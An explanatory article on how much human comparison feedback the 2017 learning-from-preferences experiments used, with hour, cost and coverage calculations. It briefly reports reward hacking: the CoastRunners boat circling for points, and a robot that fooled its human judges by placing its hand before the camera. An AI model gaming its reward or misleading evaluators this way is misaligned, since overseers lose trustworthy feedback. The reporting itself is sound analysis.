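# How much human feedback the 2017 experiments on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences used

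## How the 2017 method learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and takes an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment then returns a number, the reward, which OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines as a signal of how good or bad the current state of the world is. Training changes the agent's behavior to make its total reward as large as possible. The part of the agent that chooses actions is called the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network.

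*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) describes a way to train such agents without showing them the reward. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of short video clips of the agent and asked which was better. A second neural network learned from the answers to predict reward, and the agent trained on those predictions. The paper reports using about 700 comparisons for a simulated robot task, 5,500 for an Atari game and 900 to teach a robot backflips.

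### Why the authors avoided a hand-written reward

Normally a programmer writes the reward as a formula or uses an existing one, such as a game's score. Either can lead to behavior the programmer didn't intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress toward the finish. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

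Many tasks don't come with a score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings. A simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces behavior that satisfies the formula without doing what its writer wanted. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of unexpected behavior in AI systems and argue that newer, larger models still have these failures, sometimes in a worse form.

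One alternative is to have a person demonstrate the task and train the agent to copy them. That fails when nobody can demonstrate it, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Another is to have a person watch the agent and score what it does, using the scores as the reward. But deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had distinguished accidents caused by a wrong objective from those caused by an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. Using a human scorer replaces the first problem with the second. The 2017 method gets around this by training a model to score the agent in the person's place.

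### Three processes running at once

The method uses two networks, a policy and a reward model, which the paper calls a "reward predictor". The reward model takes what the agent observed and did at a time step and outputs a number for that step. In the runs with human judges, neither network received the true reward, which is the score defined by the game or simulator. The researchers used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done.

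Training consists of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. Software cuts the resulting behavior into clips of one to two seconds, puts them in pairs and sends the pairs to a judge.
3. Supervised learning, the standard technique of fitting a network to known answers, adjusts the reward model to match the judge's answers so far.

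The three processes run asynchronously, so none waits for another to finish. The first sends behavior to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first. The earliest pairs of clips come from an untrained policy that moves more or less at random. Later pairs come from the agent's current behavior, and questions become less frequent as training goes on. Collecting comparisons this way throughout training is called online feedback. It matters because an improving policy gets into situations that the first clips did not contain.

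*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behavior that achieves it. That separation saves human time. In an Atari run, the reward model supplied a reward for each of 50 million time steps, while people compared a few thousand pairs of clips.

For the first process, the researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C, the synchronous form of an algorithm called A3C) for the Atari games. Both are policy gradient methods, which had worked well with changing rewards in earlier work. The reward changes here because every new batch of answers alters the reward model that the policy is training on. The researchers kept settings already known to work and tuned only the bonus that TRPO agents receive for varying their actions. An agent whose actions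 become too repetitive can explore too little when the predicted reward changes.

### The four answers

A judge saw the two clips side by side above four buttons, labeled "left is better," "right is better," "it's a tie" and "can't tell." Contractors had written instructions to pick the clip in which better things happen and to go only by what they could see in it. The second rule was necessary because the two clips almost never start from the same situation. In the Atari games, contractors were to ignore whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level. They were to answer "tie" if the clips looked about equally good, and "can't tell" if they could not follow what was happening.

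Each usable answer goes into a database as the two clips plus a pair of numbers, μ₁ and μ₂, which add up to 1. "Left" becomes (1, 0), "right" becomes (0, 1) and a tie becomes (0.5, 0.5). The software discards pairs marked "can't tell", so the time spent judging them doesn't help train the reward model. Contractors judging Atari clips were instructed to give that answer only when they were really confused.

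The reward model learns about the goal only through these answers, so it can only be as good as what the judge sees. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the judge. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

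### From an answer to a reward

The reward model gives one number per time step, but a judge's answer is about a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues bridge the gap by adding up the predicted rewards over each clip. With R₁ and R₂ as the two sums, the predicted probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

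Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded answers come out as probable as possible. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the stored comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the judge's choice. Training reduces the loss by raising the predicted rewards along the preferred clip relative to those along the other. In the Atari experiments, each answer covers a clip's full 25 time steps without identifying the moment that decided the choice, so the network has to learn from many overlapping comparisons which kinds of moments people like.

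People also slip. In the formula as it stands, the probability of choosing the worse clip shrinks toward zero as the gap widens, so a single wrong click on an obvious pair produces a very large loss and pulls hard on the network. The authors therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. imitation, an open-source library that later reimplemented the method, contains the correction as a line of code, which at a 10% noise setting amounts to

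$$P_{\text{adjusted}} = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times P$$

The adjusted probability always stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single clear answer adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, even if it is wrong. Because a random answer is right half the time, assuming that 10% of answers are random implies a 5% error rate on the easiest pairs.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3.2 for the left clip and 1.8 for the right. The difference is 1.4, and the formula gives a probability of 0.80 that the judge prefers the left one. After the allowance for random answers this becomes 0.77. The loss then depends on the button the judge presses:

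| Answer | Recorded as (μ₁, μ₂) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | (1, 0) | 0.26 |
| Right is better | (0, 1) | 1.48 |
| It's a tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.87 |
| Can't tell | not recorded | none |

If the model predicts a higher total reward for the left clip, an answer of "left" changes the model little. An answer of "right" moves the two predicted totals closer together, and similar answers after it can reverse their order. A tie also moves the totals together, and its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when they are equal. Ties therefore carry information, but "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adds that this holds only if they are not too common.

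The method assumes the same 10% for every pair of clips, though a person probably makes more mistakes on confusing clips than on plain ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) observe that most earlier work on noisy preferences used such uniform noise, and they study errors that depend on what the clips contain.

Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. Both clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward of every time step doesn't change any prediction. Before the policy trains on the predicted rewards, the 2017 method shifts them to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. In their 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues kept the formula,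 the loss and the coding of answers. They settled on 0.05 by trial and error and report that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to this scale.

### Three reward models and the pairs they disagree on

The reward model, described so far as one network, was normally an ensemble of three in the 2017 experiments, and their normalized outputs were averaged. Each network trained on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units for the robots and four convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, for Atari. The Atari networks read the last four frames of the game.

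Even a small network can memorize several hundred answers without learning anything general. To guard against this, the method held back a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) to check each member of the ensemble. It adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data.

The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and Christiano and colleagues specify in the conference version of the paper that these came from the agent's latest behavior. Each of the three members predicted which clip the judge would prefer, and the software showed the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the predicted probabilities that the judge will prefer the left clip are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an answer will correct at least one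 member, but it will probably be less informative if all three predictions are 0.8.

The imitation library offers three interpretations of "varied most": the variance of the members' summed reward differences, of their probabilities, or of their votes for one clip or the other. With three members, a vote can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so votes alone cannot rank one disputed pair above another. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its rule as a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and in some tasks the rule did worse than picking pairs at random.

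### What the experiments compared

The 2017 experiments tested the method in two domains. The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent controls the joints of simple bodies to make them run, swim, reach or balance. The Atari tasks were seven games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection in which the agent plays from the screen image.

In both domains, the experiments compared three kinds of training. The first used human comparisons, mostly from contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and in a few cases from the authors. A run's comparison budget is the number of comparisons it used. The papers also call a comparison a label or a query.

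The second kind used synthetic comparisons. A program, which the paper calls a synthetic oracle, replaced the person and immediately picked whichever clip had the higher total of true reward. It made no mistakes and had no "can't tell" option, but it declared a tie when the totals were equal. This happened fairly often in games where points are rare and both clips scored zero. Christiano and colleagues describe one algorithm for both kinds of judge, so the 10% allowance for random answers apparently applied to the synthetic oracle too, although it never answered at random. The default synthetic judge in the imitation library draws its answers from the preference formula, so it sometimes picks the worse clip. Budgets measured with the two synthetic judges are therefore not directly comparable.

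The third kind was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, without a judge or a reward model. The authors aimed to come close to this baseline with far less information about the goal.

The gap between true-reward training and synthetic comparisons shows how much performance is lost when the reward has to be inferred from choices between clips. The gap between synthetic and human comparisons shows the effect of using human judgments, which can help or hurt. People make errors and disagree with one another, but they may also give credit for partial progress that the true reward ignores. Rewarding partial progress, known as reward shaping, can make a task easier to learn, though DeepMind (2020) points out that it can also change which behavior is best, as the targets in CoastRunners did. Training on human feedback can therefore outperform training on the true reward, a possibility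 the 2017 authors raised beforehand.

Chance affects all of these comparisons, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their random choices, can end very differently. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" averages three or five runs for the synthetic and true-reward conditions, but reports a single run for each result with human judges.

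## Counting the comparisons, the hours and the cost

Christiano and colleagues report five comparison budgets for the runs with human judges. They give one average time for the contractors' judgments, 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. Multiplying each budget by that time gives the human time for each run.

| Training run | Comparisons | Judges | Time at 3 s each | Time at 5 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
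| Each of eight robot tasks | 700 | Contractors, except for two tasks | 35 min | 58 min |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | 4 h 35 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Backflips (Hopper robot) | 900 | Authors | 45 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Moving on one leg (Half-Cheetah robot) | 800 | Authors | 40 min | 1 h 7 min |
| Keeping level with other cars (Enduro) | about 1,300 | Authors | 1 h 5 min | 1 h 48 min |

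One of the authors judged only two of the robot tasks, Reacher (a robot arm) and Cheetah (a running robot), because time was short. The 18 runs add up to 47,100 comparisons, or between 39 and 65 hours of judging.

The last row of the table is a little uncertain. The paper credits all three new behaviors to feedback from the authors, but the written instructions for contractors include a line on this version of Enduro, so contractors may have judged an earlier attempt.

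Synthetic comparisons took no human time. The robot experiments used 350, 700 or 1,400 of them. The paper's Atari section repeats those three numbers, apparently by mistake, since it then discusses results with 3,300 synthetic comparisons.

### Seconds per answer and total hours

The authors conclude from the average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that their experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Both ends of that range are a bit low. Finishing 5,500 comparisons in five hours would leave 3.3 seconds for each, and at 4 seconds each they would take just over six hours. Finishing 700 in half an hour would leave 2.6 seconds for each, which is less than the stated average.

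The paper's introduction gives an even lower minimum of fifteen minutes. That would leave 1.3 seconds for each of 700 comparisons, less than the 1.5 seconds a robot clip lasts. At the reported speed, a person can answer only 180 to 300 questions in fifteen minutes, and no human budget in the paper is that small. The number could come from an early experiment, but the authors don't explain it. The lowest figure that fits both the budgets and the reported speed is 35 minutes.

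In a cost estimate that appears only in the preprint of the paper, the authors equate 5,000 comparisons with roughly five hours of work, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that pace, an Atari game takes five and a half hours, so the five-hour maximum looks like a rounded number. A robot task takes 42 minutes, the backflip 54 minutes and the one-legged run 48 minutes, which agrees with the paper's statement that the backflip and the one-legged run each took less than an hour. Leike and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's announcement that as little as 30 minutes could be enough, and gave the backflip as an example of what people could teach this way. If the half hour applies to the backflip, the judge answered every two seconds.

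Ibarz and colleagues gave a rate of 750 comparisons an hour for their 2018 experiments. At that rate, the 5,500 comparisons in a 2017 Atari run would take 7.3 hours, so five to seven hours is a safer estimate than "up to five".

Showing shorter clips would not have saved much time. According to the preprint, people needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, whereas with longer ones the judging time grew roughly in line with the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length at which judging time grew this way. The conference version reports that in early experiments, cutting clips below one or two seconds did not significantly reduce the time per label. Both versions imply that each question took some minimum time, however short the clips were. Christiano and colleagues also estimate that comparing whole runs of behavior instead of clips,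 as earlier researchers had asked people to do, would take about ten times as much human time per answer.

### When the questions came

People did not answer at a steady rate. Each run began with a batch of comparisons between clips from an untrained policy. For the robots this batch was 25% of the total, or 175 of 700. For Atari it was 500 of 5,500, about 9%. After that, the software asked for comparisons at a rate that fell as training went on. With T as the amount of training so far, the rates were proportional to

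$$\text{robots: } \frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6} \qquad\qquad \text{Atari: } \frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

Both fractions start at 1. The Atari rate drops to a half when T reaches 5 million and to a tenth at 45 million. The authors wanted a good reward model early, because a policy that trains on a bad one may never recover.

How front-loaded was this? Adding up the Atari rate from the start of training to a point T gives a total proportional to

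$$\int_0^T \frac{5 \times 10^6}{t + 5 \times 10^6}\, dt = 5 \times 10^6 \,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{5 \times 10^6}\right)$$

The Atari runs lasted 50 million timesteps. If T counts timesteps, the logarithm at the end of training is ln 11. Half of the 5,000 later comparisons have come in when the logarithm reaches half of ln 11, which happens when

$$1 + \frac{T}{5 \times 10^6} = \sqrt{11} \approx 3.32$$

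This gives T ≈ 11.6 million, or 23% of the run. By the same formula, judges answered about 1,450 questions in the first tenth of training after the initial batch, and about 200 in the last tenth.

The 23% figure assumes that T, which the paper gives in "frames", counts the agent's timesteps. An Atari agent acts once every four game frames, so 50 million timesteps are 200 million game frames. If T counted game frames, the halfway point would come at 13.5% of training. Timesteps are more likely, because Ibarz and colleagues defined T as the agent's steps when they reused the formula in 2018. The rate also fell only once every 5 million frames, not continuously. If each block of 5 million timesteps kept the rate from its start, the halfway point would come earlier, at about 19%.

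In the Atari runs, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the formula, people had given 3,000 answers, the initial 500 plus half of the remaining 5,000, by the same 23% mark. From then on, each new answer replaced the oldest one. The initial comparisons of random play were all gone by about a third of the way through the run, and by the end the reward model was training on a little over half of the 5,500 answers.

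The schedule was approximate with real people because contractors worked at uneven rates. The authors attribute the irregular progress of one robot, Hopper, to a contractor who did not follow the usual schedule.

People who try to reproduce the schedule from OpenAI's released code will get a different one. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* presents RL-Teacher as an open-source implementation of the feedback interface. RL-Teacher's documentation uses the same initial batch of 175 in its example with a human judge, but in its synthetic runs the rate falls exponentially, so the total levels off at a chosen number. Under the paper's formula, the total keeps growing without limit, but ever more slowly, for as long as training continues.

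### The share of the agent's experience that people judged

According to the abstract of the published paper, people gave feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions with the environment. For Atari this is correct. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 timesteps, so

$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{275{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%$$

This is an upper limit, because two clips can overlap. Ibarz and colleagues used the same method to calculate that 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps.

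However, the abstract on the conference's web page for Christiano and colleagues' paper gives the share as "about 0.1%". The conference's data file for the paper contains both numbers, one in the abstract field and the other in the full text. DeepMind's June 2017 announcement also says "around 0.1%", so the smaller figure was public from the start.

It is hard to get 0.1% from the Atari budget. Counting only one clip of each pair gives 0.28%, and 0.1% would correspond to 1,000 comparisons in a run of 50 million timesteps. Dividing the 275,000 timesteps shown by 200 million game frames gives 0.14%, but that mixes two units, and nothing in the paper indicates that it was done. The 0.55% is the better number to use because it follows from the published settings.

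A 1.5-second clip of robot behavior contained 15 to 60 timesteps, depending on the task. With two clips per comparison, the 700 comparisons covered 21,000 to 84,000 timesteps. For that to be under 1% of a run, the run had to last more than 2.1 million timesteps at the low end and 8.4 million at the high end.

For two of the new behaviors, the share of the agent's experience that people saw works out to more than 1%. OpenAI reported that the backflipping agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. If the 900 pairs of clips lasted 1.5 seconds each, as in the other robot runs, they add up to 45 minutes of behavior, or 1.1% of the total. The Enduro agent that kept level with other cars trained for 4 million frames on about 1,300 comparisons. People saw 1.6% of its experience if those frames were timesteps, or 6.5% if they were game frames. The abstract makes its claim about the Atari games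 and robot locomotion, so these two cases don't contradict it, but they show that a short run can use few comparisons and still need people to look at a larger share of what the agent does.

### How large was the saving?

In their conclusion, Christiano and colleagues state that learning a separate reward model can reduce "interaction complexity" by roughly three orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1,000. They don't define the term. A factor of 1,000 is the same claim as a share of 0.1%, and it runs into the same difficulty. The result depends heavily on what one counts:

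| Quantities compared | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Atari timesteps per human answer | 50,000,000 ÷ 5,500 | about 9,100 |
| Atari timesteps per timestep shown to a person | 50,000,000 ÷ 275,000 | about 180 |
| Hours of Atari play per hour of judging | 926 ÷ 5 | about 185 |
| Hours of backflip training per hour of judging | 70 ÷ less than 1 | more than 70 |

The 926 hours are 50 million timesteps at 15 per second, the speed at which the clips played.

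The first row compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies a reward at every timestep. This comparison gives a saving of nearly four orders of magnitude, but it exaggerates the human work saved, because no person would score fifteen moments of play a second. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" calls it too expensive to have a person watch and rate all of the agent's experience. Compared with that alternative, the method reduces human time by a factor of roughly 70 to 200, or about two orders of magnitude. If the judging for an Atari game takes seven hours instead of five, the factor for Atari falls to about 130.

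That is still the difference between an impractical job and a day's work. Watching 926 hours of Breakout would take one person about 23 weeks at 40 hours a week.

OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant than the backflip trained with under an hour of human feedback. Neither figure includes the time they spent building the feedback system, and a finished formula can be used to train any number of further agents without more human work.

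### What the feedback cost

The preprint gives the costs in a footnote. The authors rented a virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card for about $700 a month. An Atari run took about a day, so they put the computing cost at around $25. They priced five hours of labor at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, or about $36. The total is roughly $61 per run, and the labor works out to about 0.7 cents per answer.

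At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, the full 5,500 comparisons cost between $33 and $55 in labor. The estimate is therefore roughly right, though near the bottom of that range. At the same wage, the 700 comparisons for a robot task cost $4 to $7.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concludes from these prices that efforts to reduce the number of comparisons were "already hitting diminishing returns". When labor costs about as much as computing, even a method that needed no feedback would still leave the computing bill. The conclusion is about saving money, not about whether a further thousand answers would improve the agent.

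The inference is weaker than it sounds, because by the paper's own figures labor was 59% of the cost of a run, and halving the number of comparisons would have cut the total by 30%. The inference also holds only for judges who earn the minimum wage. If a task needed a specialist at $50 an hour, five hours would cost $250, ten times the cost of the computing. Leike, Martic and Legg, who co-wrote the paper, expressed more concern in DeepMind's announcement, where they wrote that the number of clip pairs a person had to review, several hundred to several thousand, "will need to be reduced" before the method could handle real-world problems.

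 The conference version of the paper leaves out both the footnote and the remark about diminishing returns, and keeps the three orders of magnitude.

Later researchers have agreed with the DeepMind announcement. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) call 700 comparisons for a walking robot labor-intensive and costly. They collected 86.7% more preferences with an interface for comparing groups of clips.

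### Work outside the totals

The hours above cover only the time between seeing a pair of clips and answering, not the time contractors spent preparing. They had to read the instructions and sign up for a time slot in a shared spreadsheet. The Atari instructions also told them to play the game for five minutes before judging it, since short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. Several contractors could work on the same run, and each needed that practice.

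Contractors also sometimes had to wait because the server had run out of clips. They were instructed to wait a minute, refresh the page and contact a member of the team if nothing appeared for more than a couple of minutes. An Atari run lasted about a day, so someone had to spread five to seven hours of answers over that day in roughly the right proportions. In RL-Teacher, training pauses until a person has answered the initial batch, and the person may face a blank screen while the next clip loads.

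It is also unclear whether the budgets include discarded answers. The paper uses "queries" and "labels" for the same totals, but a query answered "can't tell" yields no label. If 5,500 is the number of usable answers and judges answered "can't tell" for one pair in ten, they saw about 6,100 pairs, which adds about 37 minutes at 3.6 seconds each. The share of "can't tell" answers probably varied considerably between tasks. For one robot task, balancing a pendulum, the instructions told contractors to expect "a lot" of them because the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen.

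Each published budget covers one run with a method that already worked, so the largest omission may be the work that came before the reported runs. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" mentions early experiments that led to useful changes to the method and compared clip lengths, and an adjustment to one setting of the robots' learning algorithm. It doesn't report how many comparisons people answered in that period, or whether any runs with human judges failed and had to start over.

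## Eight simulated robot tasks with 700 comparisons

Each of the eight robot tasks had a budget of 700 comparisons, the smallest used. The tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard environments for reinforcement learning. In five of them, a robot has to travel to the right. In the other three, an arm reaches for a target, a cart balances one pole, and a cart balances two poles. Christiano and colleagues included the single-pole task for comparison because earlier work on learning from preferences had studied tasks of about that difficulty.

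The contractors' instructions had a short rule for each robot:

| Task | Robot | What the judge should prefer | Further rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg | Center of the body moves right | If roughly tied, the higher center wins |
| Walker | Two legs | Center of the body moves right | If roughly tied, the higher center wins |
| Swimmer | Jointed chain in fluid | Center moves right as fast as possible | None |
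| Cheetah | Flat, two-legged runner | Moves right as fast as possible | None |
| Ant | Four legs | Stands upright or, failing that, has its center as high as possible | If both or neither stand upright, the one moving right faster wins |
| Reacher | Two-jointed arm | Tip of the arm stays close to a red dot | A steady middling distance beats near, then far |
| Pendulum | Cart with one pole | Pole points approximately up | A pole that is visibly up beats one that is out of view |
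| Double pendulum | Cart with two linked poles | Both poles point approximately up, cart near the center | A steady middling height beats high, then low |

### How the authors changed the tasks

In the standard tasks, an episode (one attempt) often ends when the robot falls. The documentation of Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, gives Hopper's default episode length as 1,000 timesteps. The episode stops early if the robot's height drops below 0.7 or its torso leans more than 0.2 radians either way, which usually means it has fallen.

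This rule reveals part of the goal. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and predicts a reward of 1 at every timestep. A robot that falls after 50 timesteps collects 50, and one that stays up for the whole episode collects 1,000, so ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the robot to stay up without any comparisons. If the model predicted −1 at every timestep, the robot would learn to fall as soon as possible. The 2017 method centers its predictions on zero, which weakens the effect but doesn't rule it out. The rule reveals the most in the standard Pendulum task, where the reward is 1 at every timestep until the pole falls, so the rule for ending the episode is effectively the whole goal.

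Christiano and colleagues therefore let episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty to the true reward for leaving the permitted range. The agent had to learn about this penalty from comparisons. Without this change, the agent would have received information beyond what the 700 comparisons provided.

The change also used up some of the 700 comparisons, because a robot that has fallen can now lie there for the rest of the episode, and clips of it are hard to rank. The instructions for Pendulum warned contractors to expect "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen".

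The researchers also removed the penalties for large torques, the turning forces that the robot applies at its joints. People can't see torque in a video, so their comparisons could have taught the agent to limit it only by accident. If the penalty had stayed in the true reward, the runs trained on human feedback would still have lost points for large torques. The effect on Hopper was probably small, since Gymnasium's example for that robot gives the penalty a weight of only 0.001. Because of both changes, scores from these experiments are not directly comparable with published scores on the standard tasks.

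### A simple goal to learn

The judges watched video, but the reward model took numbers from the simulator as input, such as joint angles and velocities. The true rewards are simple functions of such numbers. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues describe them all as quadratic functions of distances, positions and velocities, and most as linear.

The preprint states in a footnote that a simpler approach would have been enough for these tasks alone. Hopper's standard observation has 11 numbers. A quadratic function of them has 77 coefficients, not counting the constant, which comparisons can't determine, so 700 comparisons provide about nine per coefficient. The researchers used a neural network because they also wanted to teach behaviors whose reward has no such simple form.

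The difficulty of the problem also depends on the network's inputs. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used its own version of the eight tasks, points out that the 2017 paper doesn't specify whether the inputs included the walking and running robots' positions. Including the position would make the reward much easier to learn, because the reward is linear in the change in the robot's horizontal position. The 2021 researchers left it out. They also could not find the exact penalties for falling or the frame rate of each task, and the code for the original experiments was not available.

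The figure of 700 comparisons is therefore evidence about goals that a short formula can express in terms of the network's inputs. It doesn't show how many comparisons a robot would need to learn to judge from camera images whether a table is clean.

### Did 700 comparisons match the true reward?

Each task had five runs trained on the true reward, five each on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic comparisons, and one on 700 human comparisons. Across the eight tasks, that makes 40 runs with the true reward, 120 with synthetic comparisons and 8 with human comparisons. The synthetic runs used 98,000 comparisons in total, which would have taken people between 82 and 136 hours at the contractors' speed.

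Christiano and colleagues write that 700 comparisons were enough to "nearly match reinforcement learning on all of these tasks". They support this with learning curves, which plot the true reward against the amount of training. They give no table of final scores and don't define "nearly", so the claim is hard to check precisely. The 2021 researchers used a scale that makes such claims easier to test:

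$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{G - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Here G is the total true reward earned by the agent being tested, G_random is the total earned by an agent acting at random, and G_true is the total earned by an agent trained on the true reward. A score of 100 means the tested agent earned as much as the one trained on the true reward. The 2017 claim could mean a score of 95 on every task, or 95 on some and 80 on others.

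The averages also hide differences between runs. In the experiments, training on a learned reward was less stable and more variable than training on the true reward, although average performance was comparable. Each point on a curve is also an average over five consecutive batches of experience, which smooths out short collapses. Someone who trains a single robot once with 700 comparisons may therefore get noticeably worse results than the average curve suggests.

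There is even less evidence for human comparisons, because each task has only one run, but the eight runs together provide some. If all eight count as successes, a method with a 69% chance of success on each run would produce that result about 5% of the time. So the results could come from a method that always works with real judges, but they don't rule out one that fails in a quarter of runs. The calculation also assumes that the paper reports every completed human run.

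The tasks don't all provide equally good evidence about contractors:

- **Reacher and Cheetah:** the judge was one of the authors, so these runs don't show that people unfamiliar with the method can teach the task.
- **Hopper:** the contractor's unusual schedule may have disturbed the run.
- **Ant:** the instructions put standing upright ahead of speed, so the judges were working toward a somewhat different goal from the simulator's.
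- **Walker, Swimmer, Pendulum and Double pendulum:** contractors judged the clips, and the paper mentions no irregularities.

Only the last four straightforwardly test contractors on the simulator's own goal, and one of those is the simple pole, included for comparison with earlier work. The broader claim about all eight tasks may still be right, but the evidence for it comes mostly from synthetic comparisons.

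More comparisons would probably have helped. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained five of the same robots, reports generally higher rewards with 1,400 human comparisons than with 700.

### Why 1,400 comparisons could beat the true reward

Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward, which surprised Christiano and colleagues. A reviewer of their paper called the result "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The reviewer thought that training on the synthetic judge's answers should do strictly worse, because those answers are derived from the true reward and contain less information than it does.

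An algorithm that always found the best policy for its reward could not score higher on the original reward by training on a different one. TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots, improves a policy in small steps and may never find the best one. Training it on a somewhat different reward, such as the learned one, can therefore in principle produce a policy that scores higher on the original reward.

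The first suggestion in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was reward shaping, meaning that the reward model might assign positive rewards to any behavior that is usually followed by high reward. For example, Hopper might crouch and then leap forward. The true reward depends mostly on forward movement, so the crouch earns little and the leap earns a lot. But the synthetic judge's answer applies to the whole clip, so if crouches often appear in winning clips, the reward model may predict a fairly high reward for crouching too. The policy then gets credit for the crouch immediately and doesn't have to discover that it leads to a leap.

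This explanation requires the reward model to be wrong about the crouch, but more comparisons should reduce that error. Other clips will contain crouches that lead nowhere, and fitting the answers about those clips lowers the predicted reward for crouching. Yet the advantage over the true reward appeared at the largest comparison budget. The explanation could still hold if smaller budgets also produced harmful errors that outweighed the useful ones, but the paper doesn't test this.

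Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the agent's situation looks, not only by the reward earned in it. Such judgments would also shape the reward. But this can explain only an advantage from human comparisons, since the synthetic comparisons don't account for what might happen after a clip ends.

The conference version mentions two further possibilities that the preprint does not: small changes in the relative scale of rewards, and the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its actions. The two are connected because the same bonus counts for less when the other rewards are larger. The method rescales predicted rewards for the robots to a standard deviation of 1, and agents training on them received an entropy bonus of 0.01, or 0.001 for Swimmer. With a bonus of 0.01, multiplying the other rewards by 5 changes the bonus's relative weight as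 much as cutting it to 0.002 would.

The appendix describes the bonus only for agents trained on predicted rewards. The agents trained on the true reward apparently did not receive it, in which case the two groups differed in how much they explored as well as in their reward. A simple check, which the paper does not report, would have been to train again on the true reward with the same rescaling and bonus. If the advantage had disappeared, shaping would not have been needed to explain it.

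Chance is a fourth possible explanation. The advantage was slight, each curve averaged only five runs, and runs with a learned reward varied more than the others. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports no significance test. The result is reasonable evidence that a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons works at least about as well as the true reward on these tasks, but weak evidence that it works better.

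### How human comparisons did against synthetic ones

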